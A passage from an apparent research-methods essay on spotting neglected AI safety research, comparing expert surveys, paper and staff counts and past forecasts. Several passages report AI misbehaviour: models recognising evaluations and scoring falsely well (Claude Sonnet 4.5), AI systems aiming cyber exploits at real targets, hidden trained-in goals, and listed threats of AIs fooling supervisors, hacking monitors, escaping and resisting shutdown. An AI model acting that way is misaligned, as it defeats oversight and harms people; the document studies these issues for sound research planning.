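O'Brien and colleagues hoped that having everyone rate their own area would make this bias more uniform. The bias wouldn't change the ranking if all specialists inflated their ratings equally, but they probably don't. The three people who rated theoretical research on deep learning gave two of its four areas an average importance of only 2. In Boudreau and colleagues' grant experiment, evaluators were hardest on the proposals closest to their own expertise. So the ranking may partly measure how critical each group of specialists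 is of its own area.

A better design would ask respondents to name their specialty, then have them rate some randomly chosen areas outside it. If interpretability researchers rate an interpretability topic 4.6 and other informed researchers rate it 3.4, the survey should report both numbers.

Self-selection also weakens one of the survey's more optimistic findings. Fifty-two of the 53 respondents gave at least one area 4 or more on both questions, which O'Brien and colleagues called a strong signal for funders. But each respondent rated about ten areas, in fields they had chosen. Someone with a 30% chance of rating any one area that highly would have a 97% chance of doing so at least once in ten ratings (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

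### The sixteen missing areas

After each category, the survey asked whether any important areas were missing. Respondents suggested 16, even though about 15 experts had already helped revise the list. The paper gives the number of suggestions in a footnote but doesn't name the areas. These could have been the survey's most useful answers for finding gaps, because an interviewer could have asked other people about each one.

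The survey also didn't ask how many people or how much money each area already had, so O'Brien and colleagues go beyond the ratings when they conclude that tests for dangerous abilities are "undercapitalized". The free-text answers offer a little support for this conclusion, as five of the 31 respondents who prioritised these areas said the main bottleneck was a lack of funding for top talent.

### Who answers expert surveys

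A low response rate distorts a survey's results most when people who answer have different opinions from those who don't. *Who are our experts?* (2020) compared the two groups in a survey about trials held after armed conflicts, which 85 of 415 scholars completed. The predicted chance of taking part was 49% for scholars whose work closely matched the topic and 13% for those whose work was loosely related. Both estimates are very uncertain, but the difference was clear. This self-selection is useful if the survey asks for facts, because specialists know more of them, but in a survey about which research deserves money, it gives more weight to the people with the most to gain.

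Highly cited scholars were also less likely to answer. The same was true of AI researchers in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), where authors with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited. Referrals, however, tend to lead interviewers to prominent people. A topic that does well in both interviews and a survey therefore deserves more confidence than one that does well in two surveys that both underrepresent prominent researchers.

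A simple formula shows how much self-selection could matter. Suppose that a share s of respondents hold a view, and that people who hold it are r times as likely to answer as people who don't. The share of everyone invited who hold it is then:

s ÷ (s + r(1 − s))

If 60% of respondents call a topic neglected, and people who hold that view are three times as likely to respond (r = 3), only 33% of the people invited would agree. One commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a discussion of AI Impacts' results, thought a threefold effect was implausibly large because the invitation had only mentioned progress in AI. That seems reasonable for a vague invitation, but a survey that advertises its subject could easily have an effect this large. In the survey about trials, a close match with the topic made people nearly four times as likely to answer.

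Researchers can reduce this problem and test for it. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group wrote to every author it could find who had published in six leading AI venues, paid respondents, sent many reminders and kept the invitation vague. About 15% took part. The median respondent put the chance of advanced AI causing human extinction or a similar disaster at 5%. To check whether worried people had pushed this figure up, AI Impacts looked only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%. A survey of research gaps could make a similar check by recalculating each topic's score without the people who work on it.

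### What outsiders don't know

Surveying people outside AI safety might correct the field's blind spots, but outsiders may not know what AI safety researchers are already doing. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. Most were academics, and about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part.

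| Idea | Never heard of it or only heard of it | Know it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than people) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence (agents with different goals pursuing the same subgoals, such as self-preservation) | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 8% |

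The paper's abstract wrongly states that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence. That figure is the share who knew it fairly well or well. At least 37% had heard of it, and probably more, since the remaining 63% includes people who had heard the term but knew nothing else about it.

Someone can also have considered an idea without knowing the term for it. In the survey, 51% of respondents agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. And 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a technique from ordinary machine learning.

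Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. People who were already worried may also have read more about safety. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short passages to read, and their opinions barely changed. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per passage, and people can't learn much of the research in a few minutes.

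Outsiders are therefore a poor source on how many people study scalable oversight, and their opinion on whether that number is enough means little if they have never heard of the topic. They can be more useful on methods and harms that insiders overlook. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics for *Studying People to Study AI*. Of these, 32 were technical and the rest worked on governance, ethics or AI's effects on society. Respondents broadly agreed that the field needs more evidence from studies of people, such as interviews and behavioural experiments. Technical researchers tended to value such studies less, so someone who asked only technical insiders could easily have missed this gap.

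However, Bo and colleagues set out to study this kind of research, so their respondents didn't pick it from a range of gaps. The 17 people they interviewed afterwards had volunteered, and were probably more interested in such work than most. The nearest area in the IAPS survey, human–AI interaction and collaboration, ranked 57th of 76, though with only four or five ratings. A researcher could test whether this is a blind spot by showing technical researchers a specific example of a missing study and asking what they would object to.

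### Why studies name different priorities

Technical safety research came tenth of 14 sub-fields in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the February 2026 poll of summit attendees, yet everything in the IAPS ranking is technical. Other studies also disagree about what comes first:

| Study | Who answered | What they judged | What came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 specialists | Importance and tractability of technical areas | Forecasting new abilities |
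| Berg and colleagues | About 125 alignment researchers | Promise of alignment approaches | Evaluations and interpretability |
| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* | 58 summit attendees | Sub-fields needing significantly more resources | Advocacy |
| Gekker and colleagues | 14 workshop participants | Importance of AI security projects | A strategy to deter theft or sabotage |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 3,718 AI researchers | The one thing that worries them most about AI | Malicious use |

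Some of these differences come from the options people were given. Advocacy, for example, wasn't on the IAPS survey's list. Others come from what people were asked. Respondents to the IAPS survey ranked controlling access to AI models joint third for importance but only 44th for promise, because they doubted that $10 million would achieve much. A funder with $200 million could reasonably start with the importance ratings.

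Two studies can also seem to disagree more than they do when their rankings use different criteria. Confidential computing came fourth for importance in the ranking by Gekker and colleagues, but 23rd for promise in the IAPS survey. It came joint seventh for importance in that survey, so most of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing importance with promise.

O'Donovan and colleagues show that the format of a question can change the answers even when the same people respond. When respondents chose harms from a list, the use of data without consent was in the top three. When they wrote down their single greatest worry, only 4% mentioned privacy. Only 3% named existential risk, which O'Donovan and colleagues describe as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative risks. But the 3% figure doesn't show that the other 97% dismiss the risk, because someone can think there is a 5% chance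 of extinction, like AI Impacts' median respondent, and still worry most about misinformation.

Mechanistic interpretability was the most popular choice in *Big Picture AI Safety*, but the closest area in the IAPS survey, feature and circuit analysis, came 60th. The $10 million limit can't be the main reason for the low ranking, because the area's importance rating averaged only 3.43 out of 5. The seven people who rated its importance disagreed sharply, with a standard deviation of about 1.7. Opinion may have shifted between the two studies, or a few sceptics may have pulled down the average.

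Support for evaluations is more consistent. Respondents favored them in both the IAPS survey and Berg and colleagues' work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement, begins its main chapters with risk assessment, which includes evaluations of AI systems. This is good evidence that many experts consider evaluations important, but not that evaluations are neglected.

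### Designing a survey to test interview findings

A survey that follows interviews can be much shorter than the IAPS one. If the 546 assessments had covered 25 topics instead of 105, each topic would have had about 22. With a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of a topic's average rating would then be about 0.2, compared with 0.5 for a topic with four ratings.

As in an interview, respondents should answer the open question before they see the list, and answer questions of fact before they make judgements. The survey should also state whether the total budget is fixed and include a question on whether the respondent works on each topic. Each respondent could rate five topics they know well and five chosen at random.

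The survey's last page can ask whether the respondent would agree to a short call. If 15 of 20 interviewees called a topic neglected but only a quarter of survey respondents did, the researcher should call a few respondents who disagreed. They may know of a team the interviewees hadn't heard of, or they may have read the question differently.

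## Checking interviews against publications, staff and funding

If an informant says that nobody has published on a topic, or that fewer than five people work on it, a researcher can check the claim against papers, staff pages and grant databases. But counting papers, researchers and grants involves many small decisions, and each one can make a topic look more or less neglected than it is.

To count publications, a researcher defines the field, finds the papers in it, groups them by topic and compares the totals over time.

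### Defining the field

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses one of the broadest definitions of AI safety research. Its *How we define AI safety tools* includes any research on making AI systems do their job in the real world with few harmful side effects, such as work on explaining a model's decisions, reducing bias and coping with noisy data. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023.

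*Whose Safety?* follows the narrow definition in AI companies' safety frameworks and counts only research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. The 2026 forum post *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* uses a similar definition. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) take a broader view and argue that safety research goes well beyond existential risk.

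| Count | Where it looked | How it chose papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language articles, 2018–2023 | A classifier that imitates staff judgements | About 45,000 (2% of AI research) |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Two research databases up to November 2023, plus papers traced from 11 influential ones | People screened 2,783 candidates | 383 |
| *Whose Safety?* | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | A language model read titles and abstracts | 2,182 (3% of papers) |
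| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Three machine learning conferences, 2019–2026 | A language model read titles and abstracts | 2,328 (4% of papers) |

The definition also affects who seems to lead the field. In ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024, the ten companies with the most safety articles include IBM, Bosch and Baidu, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Few of the insiders a funder would interview would call those ten the main AI safety companies.

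Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers they reviewed into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers in data, and the rarest was undesirable behaviour, which includes research on corrigibility. The count shows that corrigibility is rare in peer-reviewed journals and conferences. It is weaker evidence for an informant's claim that corrigibility is neglected, because the search left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss such topics, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge.

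### Finding the papers

Keyword searches can return irrelevant papers when a term has several meanings, and miss relevant ones when researchers use a different term. Arb Research, which compiles the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, searched for "alignment" and had to remove papers about indexing sequences. It also searched for "steerability", because some academics use that word for similar work.

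In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) tested their keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand. The keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but with false positive rates of 41% and 56%. A language model then checked every match in the full search, which cut 11,831 papers to 6,442. The 91% is probably too high, because the test papers came from the same surveys they had used to choose the keywords.

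Interviewees can provide a fairer test of how many papers a search misses. Suppose a search finds five papers on a topic. The researcher then asks interviewees to list every paper they know on it, and they name ten. The search had found four of those ten, so it catches about 40% of the topic's papers, and the topic has about 12 in total (5 ÷ 0.4 = 12.5). A funder who saw only the five might think the topic was less than half its real size.

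The 40% is very uncertain because it was tested on only ten papers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 74%, so the total could be between the 11 papers already known and about 40. The estimated total is also likely to be too low. Famous papers are easier for both interviewees and search engines to find, which makes the search look better than it is.

Language models take account of context better than keyword searches do, but they still misclassify papers. *Whose Safety?* used a second model to repeat some of the classification. The two models' labels matched 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged in safety or ethics at all, but only 85% of the time on whether that concern was central enough to count. One of the authors then judged the cases where the labels differed and chose the original label 73% of the time. This check can't catch errors that both models made.

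### Grouping papers by topic

In both conference counts, each paper appears under only one topic. This works poorly for a topic like AI control, the study of how to get useful work out of AI systems that may be trying to subvert their overseers. A paper on catching a model that sabotages its task, for example, could count as control, monitoring or red-teaming.

*Whose Safety?* lists two papers on control, and *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* lists nine. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists 22 for a single year. It includes blog posts and papers that haven't been peer-reviewed, which explains some of the difference, and the single-topic rule may explain some of the rest. Arb Research names Redwood Research, the UK AI Security Institute and three leading AI companies as working on control, but someone who saw only the conference counts would think almost nobody studies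 it.

Broad groups can hide a gap, just as narrow ones can create one. *Whose Safety?* counts 761 papers on interpretability, more than on any other safety topic. A funder can't tell from that total whether anyone is studying, for example, how to read the internal activity of a model that is trying to hide its plans.

### Comparing totals over time

A topic's share of papers can collapse while the number of papers on it grows. In *Whose Safety?*, agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. But the total number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282, so the number on agent foundations went from six to about eight. An informant who says the topic is dying and one who says it is as active as ever could both cite these figures.

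Comparing different editions of a database is riskier still. The 2018–2023 edition of ETO's data implies about 13,500 safety articles with American authors (30% of 45,000), while the 2019–2024 edition has 11,829. Moving the window forward a year drops 2018 and adds 2024, so the total could fall only if Americans published fewer safety articles in 2024 than in 2018. Yet the newer edition shows American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024. ETO's records or classifier most likely changed between editions, so researchers should compare years within one edition.

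The field's overall growth is much less doubtful. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports that safety rose from 0.3% of papers in 2019 to 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026. *Whose Safety?* puts the 2025 share at 6.4%, using a different set of conferences. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because both studies used DeepSeek language models to classify the papers.

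### Which problems the research addresses

Arb Research organises the field by research agenda instead of by paper. An agenda, such as AI control, is a line of work that may span several organisations. For the 2025 edition, the team collected more than 3,000 links from the year to November 2025, kept about 800 and sorted them into roughly 70 agendas. They spent only about two hours on each entry, but asked 50 technical researchers to check their own areas.

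They also guessed which of 13 basic problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. The list of problems comes from a 2023 post by the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, and an agenda can count towards several. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) gives the totals:

| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
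| A superintelligent AI could fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are hard to specify, and small errors could be catastrophic | 24 |
| A superintelligent AI could hack the software that monitors it | 13 |
| AI systems with different goals may all seek resources and self-preservation | 8 |
| An AI system in a closed environment might escape | 8 |
| AI systems have reasons to resist correction or shutdown | 6 |
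| Efforts to prevent catastrophe should be fair and not concentrate power | 4 |
| People may be unable to negotiate meaningfully with a superintelligent AI | 3 |
| AI with humanlike goals may still be unsafe | 3 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligent AI first | 3 |
| Preventing catastrophe may itself require dangerous AI | 1 |
| Plans that would prevent catastrophe may be too complex for people to check | 0 |

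The zero at the bottom is worth asking interviewees about, but it doesn't prove a gap. Research on supervising AI that is more capable than people might well help with plans that people can't check, and Arb Research may have filed it under the second problem. The count of three agendas for "someone else may deploy first" is also misleading, because the review leaves out most policy research, where one would expect to find work on competition between developers.

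The table counts each agenda once, however many people work on it, so it measures the variety of approaches more than the effort behind them. Arb Research warns that leaving out a paper or researcher "is not strong negative evidence about their relevance". It tries to include early, hard-to-explain work but admits that the table mostly captures problems people can already write papers about.

### What AI companies publish

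*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) looked for gaps in what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. It sorted 80 papers into 11 categories. Improving human feedback had 31 papers and mechanistic interpretability had 19. Only one paper was on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. None were on control or on multi-agent safety, which deals with risks from interactions between AI systems.

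The first version of this count had only 61 papers, according to IAPS's summary of *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. Faulty code had left out some relevant papers, and even the corrected version missed others. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind estimated that the study had missed about half of the company's mechanistic interpretability work. Conmy listed three clear omissions and two that would count only under some definitions.

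Oscar Delaney replied that most of these papers had none of the search terms in their titles and that the company's website didn't link to them. Delaney added that the study had included Anthropic's "Circuit Updates" because Anthropic's website called them a paper. The study had left out Google DeepMind blog posts that Conmy considered just as good. Part of the apparent difference between the two companies therefore came from what each called a paper. An insider spotted these errors quickly, which is a good reason to show a draft count to a few interviewees.

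Delaney and colleagues knew that companies keep some research private, so they also considered each company's incentives to do each kind of work. Companies have good reason to study robustness, for example, because it makes their products more reliable, but publishing some of that research could help attackers. A shortage of robustness papers is therefore weaker evidence of a gap than a shortage of interpretability papers, which companies can publish with little risk. Based on these incentives, they identified model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design as areas that might progress slowly without outside money.

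These results are out of date. The count found no company papers on control up to July 2024, but the 2025 Shallow Review lists all three companies among those working on control. Other studies still use the old data. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025), for example, used it for Anthropic and OpenAI in a collection of 9,439 papers on generative AI. If two counts agree, a researcher should check whether one took its data from the other.

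### Who counts as an insider

Roytburg and Miller used their 6,442 papers to study who works with whom. They labelled each author as a safety researcher, an ethics researcher or a mix, based on the keywords in that author's papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics.

Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were between two safety researchers. Either researcher in such a pair could name the other, so if each safety researcher named a co-author at random, about 85% of the names would be other safety researchers (2 × 0.735 ÷ (2 × 0.735 + 0.265)). An interviewer who starts with safety researchers and follows their referrals would seldom hear an ethics researcher's name, and could easily conclude that no one had worked on a topic that ethics researchers have studied for years.

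The divide is less stark than the headline figure suggests, though. Just over half of the authors with two or more papers counted as mixed. A random safety author could reach 16.9% of ethics authors within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% if the labels had been random. But two ethics authors were within five steps of each other only 15% of the time, so ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller also stressed that the link between the two fields depends on a few well-connected authors. The top 1% were on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields. The figure was still 53% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration comes from the shape of the network, not the divide.

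Shared authorship also doesn't show who reads whose work. But referrals give an interviewer names, so the result is a good reason to start at least one referral chain with an ethics researcher. One is easy to find, since about two-thirds of the ethics papers covered in *Whose Safety?* appeared at the same machine learning and language conferences that publish safety research.

The people a funder usually interviews may also not know many of the researchers who write safety papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found a link to a known safety organisation or funder for only 150 of 954 safety papers from 2026. Even allowing for the estimated 10% of links the search missed, more than 80% of the papers had none. Some of the people who wrote those papers may not think of themselves as safety researchers.

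### Counting staff and grants

Staff numbers are closer than paper counts to what a funder wants to know, but they are also rougher. For some agendas, Arb Research gives estimates of full-time staff:

| Agenda | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Adjusting models' behaviour through further training | More than 500 |
| Safeguards that block harmful inputs and outputs | More than 100 |
| Monitoring models' written reasoning | 10–100 |
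| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 10–50 |
| Control | 5–50 |

An informant who thinks eight people work on control and one who thinks 40 do would both be within the range. The top two rows also add up to more than the roughly 600 technical safety workers that other counts give for the whole field in 2025. The main reason is probably that Arb Research includes company teams whose training work makes models more useful as well as safer.

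Staff counts for whole organisations involve similar guesswork. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) uses guesses for the fraction of staff at broader organisations who focus on AI safety, and notes that some may be too high. For a narrow topic, a list of names is better. If three interviewees and a search of recent papers together produce 14 names, the researcher can ask each person what share of their time they spend on the topic.

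Funding is harder to break down by topic than publications or staff. Arb Research names the funders of many agendas but doesn't add up the amounts. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counts the funders named in the acknowledgements of safety papers. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, appears in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in eight. These counts show which funders' grantees publish at large conferences, but not how much money any topic receives.

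A researcher can sort the grants in a public database by topic, but many pay for an organisation's general running costs. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is larger than most topics' budgets, so the totals would depend on how the researcher divided it among topics. The safest approach is to report grants for a specific topic separately from its share of general grants, and to explain how that share was calculated.

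### What a small number can mean

A topic with few papers may be a gap or a dead end. Papers on an abandoned idea tend to appear for a while and then stop. The Shallow Review keeps a "Graveyard" of inactive agendas, which is useful to check before calling a topic neglected. It doesn't always show why the work stopped, so the next step is to interview someone who took part.

The topic may also be old work under a new name, or work too new to have its own category. The 2025 Shallow Review lists 17 papers on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Neither conference count has a category for it, so any papers on it would be scattered across other topics. A problem that has no name yet is even harder to find by keyword search. Asking an informant to describe the problem without using its usual name can suggest other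 words to search for.

Publication counts often miss recent work too. *Whose Safety?* came out in November 2026 but stops at the end of 2025, because some of the 2026 proceedings weren't available. In *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, 43% of the safety papers since 2019 are from 2026, even though that year's NeurIPS hadn't yet taken place. A count that stops in 2025 could miss almost half of the published work. Papers at these conferences also describe research that began months earlier, and insiders usually know about projects well before they appear in any count.

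Counting papers gives a breakthrough the same weight as a minor variation on an old method. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made this objection in the discussion of the company count, writing that counting papers "isn't going to be a good strategy" for comparing safety research inside and outside companies. A count also can't establish how much work a topic deserves.

### Multi-agent safety as an example

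Multi-agent safety is a good topic for combining these sources, because the few specialists who rated it in O'Brien and colleagues' survey thought it promising, while early counts found little work on it. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on it up to July 2024, though they noted that Google DeepMind had published on interactions between AI systems in general. *Whose Safety?* lists 19 papers on the topic and *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* lists 45, which is 1–2% of each total. By late 2025, Arb Research had given the topic its own section. Coefficient Giving, Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation were funding it.

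The table sets some made-up interview answers beside these real records:

| What interviewees might say | How it compares with the records | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody works on this." | The papers and funders contradict it | They don't know of the work, or they mean a narrower problem |
| "A few groups do, and it needs five times as many." | The small share of papers fits | Too few people, if their reasons are good |
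| "My company has done more than it has published." | The lack of company papers up to mid-2024 fits | Unpublished work |
| "We tried that in 2023 and gave up." | Papers on that particular method should have stopped | Work that someone tried and dropped |
| Nobody brings it up | Papers exist, perhaps by people outside the interviewees' circle | A blind spot in the sample, not necessarily a gap in the research |

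A gap that nobody has thought of would leave no trace in the interviews or in the records.

The next step depends on the answer. If interviewees say that nobody works on the topic, the researcher can show them the list of papers and ask what is still missing. They may reply that the papers study small groups of AI agents in games, while they are worried about thousands of agents trading with one another. This answer is more useful than the original, and the researcher can search separately for work on that problem. If interviewees say that the topic needs five times as many people, the researcher should ask them what the extra people would do, and ask funders whether they have turned down good proposals.

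Much of the difference between 19 and 45 papers could be new work, because the larger count includes 2026. If so, the gap may already be closing. The data behind the larger count are public, so a researcher could check the number of papers for each year in an afternoon. If most are from 2026, an informant whose impression of the topic dates from 2024 would be out of date.

Agreement between interviews and counts is weaker evidence when the two are not independent. An interviewee who says that AI companies publish nothing on multi-agent safety may be remembering the study by Delaney and colleagues. If so, that study can't independently confirm the claim. Asking "How do you know?" will often reveal this, and a new search of the companies' papers since mid-2024 would be a better test.

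## Whether past insider judgements about gaps held up

Counting papers and staff can test an informant's claim about how much work exists, but not their judgement that more would be worthwhile. The most direct test of that judgement is to check how past claims about missing research turned out.

Most outcomes fit more than one explanation. Suppose a respected researcher calls a topic neglected, and three years later 50 people work on it. The researcher may have spotted a gap early, or may have attracted those people by drawing attention to the topic. If nobody took up the topic, we can't tell whether the field was right to ignore the advice, because nobody can observe what the missing research would have found. If people did the work and it led nowhere, the idea may have been poor or they may have gone about it badly.

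An old claim is easier to test if it came with a forecast of, for example, which topics would attract more researchers. Very few people in AI safety have published such forecasts.

### Critch's forecasts for 2030

One who did is Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch scored ten areas out of 10 for how neglected they had been in 2015, how neglected they were in 2020 and how neglected they would be in 2030. Paper counts from the previous section give some idea of how five of the forecasts are doing:

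| Area | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (forecast) | Signs so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 9 | 8 | 7 | About eight conference papers in 2025, up from six in 2020 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 | More conference papers than any other safety topic |
| Fairness | 7 | 3 | 2 | About 40% of AI ethics papers |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | Unclear, since the counts cover only safety research |
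| Preference learning | 5 | 1 | 0 | Human feedback was the largest category of company safety papers up to mid-2024 |

Critch expected all ten areas to become less neglected. That was likely in a growing field, so the predicted ranking of the areas is a better test. Critch predicted that interpretability would fall from the third most neglected area to joint sixth, and that agent foundations would stay first. Both forecasts look correct so far, though their target date is still four years away.

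The small predicted improvement for agent foundations, from 8 to 7, is harder to judge. The number of papers rose slightly, but their share of safety papers fell sharply. Critch also thought about half of the world's progress in the area came from MIRI, which has since moved its main effort to public communication and policy.

Critch expected interpretability to grow because companies would use it to speed up product development, but much of the growth seems to have come from people worried about safety. Critch also recommended the area to new researchers as a safe and valuable career move, which may have contributed a little to the growth Critch predicted.

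The forecast for preference learning, which teaches AI systems what people want, had a better explanation. Critch expected companies to pursue it anyway to build products people would use, and companies later trained chatbots on human ratings. But Critch gave the area only 1 out of 10 for reducing existential risk, arguing that it would speed up the release of powerful systems, and acknowledged that this opinion was unpopular. The area's growth can't settle that argument, because it doesn't show what would have happened without the research.

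The scores also mix facts with hopes. Critch gave human–robot interaction a 4 for 2020, but would have given it a 3 based on its size alone. He added the extra point because he hoped most AI researchers would eventually move into the area.

### A list of open problems from 2022

Hendrycks and Woodside's *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022) rated 12 areas from one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Seven of the 12 got the top rating for neglectedness, so the neglectedness ratings don't separate the areas very well. Hendrycks and Woodside reported working on at least two of those seven: limiting AI systems' power and using AI to forecast world events.

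They gave transparency, their name for understanding how models work inside, one dot each for neglectedness and tractability. They pointed to a large community and tens of millions of dollars from DARPA, the US military's research agency. This seems to contradict both Critch, who had called interpretability fairly neglected two years earlier, and Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, who wrote in 2025 that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers five years earlier to hundreds.

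All three could be right, because DARPA funded a broad effort to make AI explain its decisions, while Wiblin was counting people who trace a model's computations.

The low tractability rating has a mixed record. Hendrycks and Woodside complained that transparency tools had failed to find functions that someone else had hidden in a model. In a similar test later, researchers found a secret goal that other researchers had trained into a model. But Hendrycks and Woodside also doubted that anyone could understand a complex model by building up from its smallest mechanisms, and leading interpretability researchers have since become much more doubtful about this too.

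The list made one clear forecast, that the neglect of honest AI "will probably decrease soon". Honest AI includes detecting when a model's output contradicts what the model internally represents as true. The forecast appears to have been right, since Anthropic's interpretability team now says one use of its methods is to make dishonest reasoning easier to detect. But Hendrycks and Woodside already knew of an unpublished paper on the subject. Such early knowledge is an advantage of asking insiders, though growth is easier to predict when it has already started.

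Using AI to defend against hacking was the only area with three dots for both neglectedness and tractability. It got two for importance, which now looks low. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that AI systems, including Anthropic's Claude, have aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems. This suggests that informants can be right that few people work on a problem and still underestimate how soon it will matter.

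### What became of the directions favoured in 2023

The 17 people interviewed for McLean's *What should AI safety be trying to achieve* (2024) made few dated forecasts, but they did say which research they thought would reduce existential risk the most, and why. Their reasons can be compared with what happened next.

Mechanistic interpretability was the most popular choice. Neel Nanda, an interviewee who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, put the method "in the 'big if true' category". By 2025, according to Wiblin, Nanda thought the most ambitious version was "probably dead". The earlier judgement may still have been sound, because a long shot can be worth funding even if it fails.

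In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained its change of course in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team said it had been disappointed by progress towards fully reverse-engineering neural networks, both its own and other people's. It now picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a related task it can measure on today's models, and tries the simplest methods first. The team didn't rule out that full reverse-engineering would work with more time and money.

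Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift a year later. Lindsey describes a move from trying to fully understand how models work towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The stated reasons are mostly about growing demand for such research, because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning and the company needs to investigate why they misbehave. This is only weak evidence that the older goal was a mistake, since a team can put off a good long-term project when something urgent comes up.

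McLean's summary listed several possible uses for mechanistic interpretability, including auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating major failures. Leading teams now do or pursue all three. For example, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests fell to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity linked to this recognition and partly suppressed it, which raised the rate to about 8%.

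Their very simple method, which came from comparing a single pair of prompts, did better than sparse autoencoders, a more elaborate technique for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The field had spent years on sparse autoencoders. McLean's interviewees were therefore better at naming what safety work would need than at predicting which kind of interpretability would provide it.

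The Sonnet 4.5 case also complicates the main dissenting opinion, held by Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt, who wanted more work on black-box evaluations relative to mechanistic interpretability. Cotra thought such evaluations could provide up to 85% of what was needed, while interpretability had made no progress and lacked a good definition. Evaluations did become a priority for many experts, but the Sonnet 4.5 evaluation needed help from interpretability researchers once the model could recognise that it was being tested. A funder who had backed only interpretability, the more popular direction, or only evaluations would have missed something useful.

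Two interviewees, including Greenblatt, favoured ways of controlling dangerous AI systems that don't depend on changing their goals. A ranking by number of mentions would have put this approach below interpretability, evaluations and governance. Control has since become an established agenda, and Greenblatt's employer, Redwood Research, did much to develop it. We therefore can't tell from its growth how much was due to good foresight and how much to Greenblatt and colleagues doing the work and persuading others to join them.

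### What insiders think the field did too late

Insiders' regrets are also evidence, since each one describes a gap that the field noticed late. Three interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* said that researchers had underestimated public outreach and policy, which most had long considered a dead end. One reader replied that the early focus on technical work might have been right at the time, because the first researchers had so little political skill that they would probably have failed at outreach and policy, and might have made things worse.

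The same reader made a more specific argument that the field had relied too long on theory. Evan Hubinger had defended this reliance by saying there were no capable models to experiment on, but the reader pointed out that a strong open-source Go program had been available since 2017. FAR.AI did not show until 2022 that an opponent using strange tactics could reliably beat a superhuman Go program, and the reader thought someone could have done this work years earlier.

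This kind of regret is easier to check than most because the researcher can find out when the necessary tools became available. It still depends on hindsight, because researchers in 2017 could have run hundreds of experiments and could not be sure which would turn out to be interesting.

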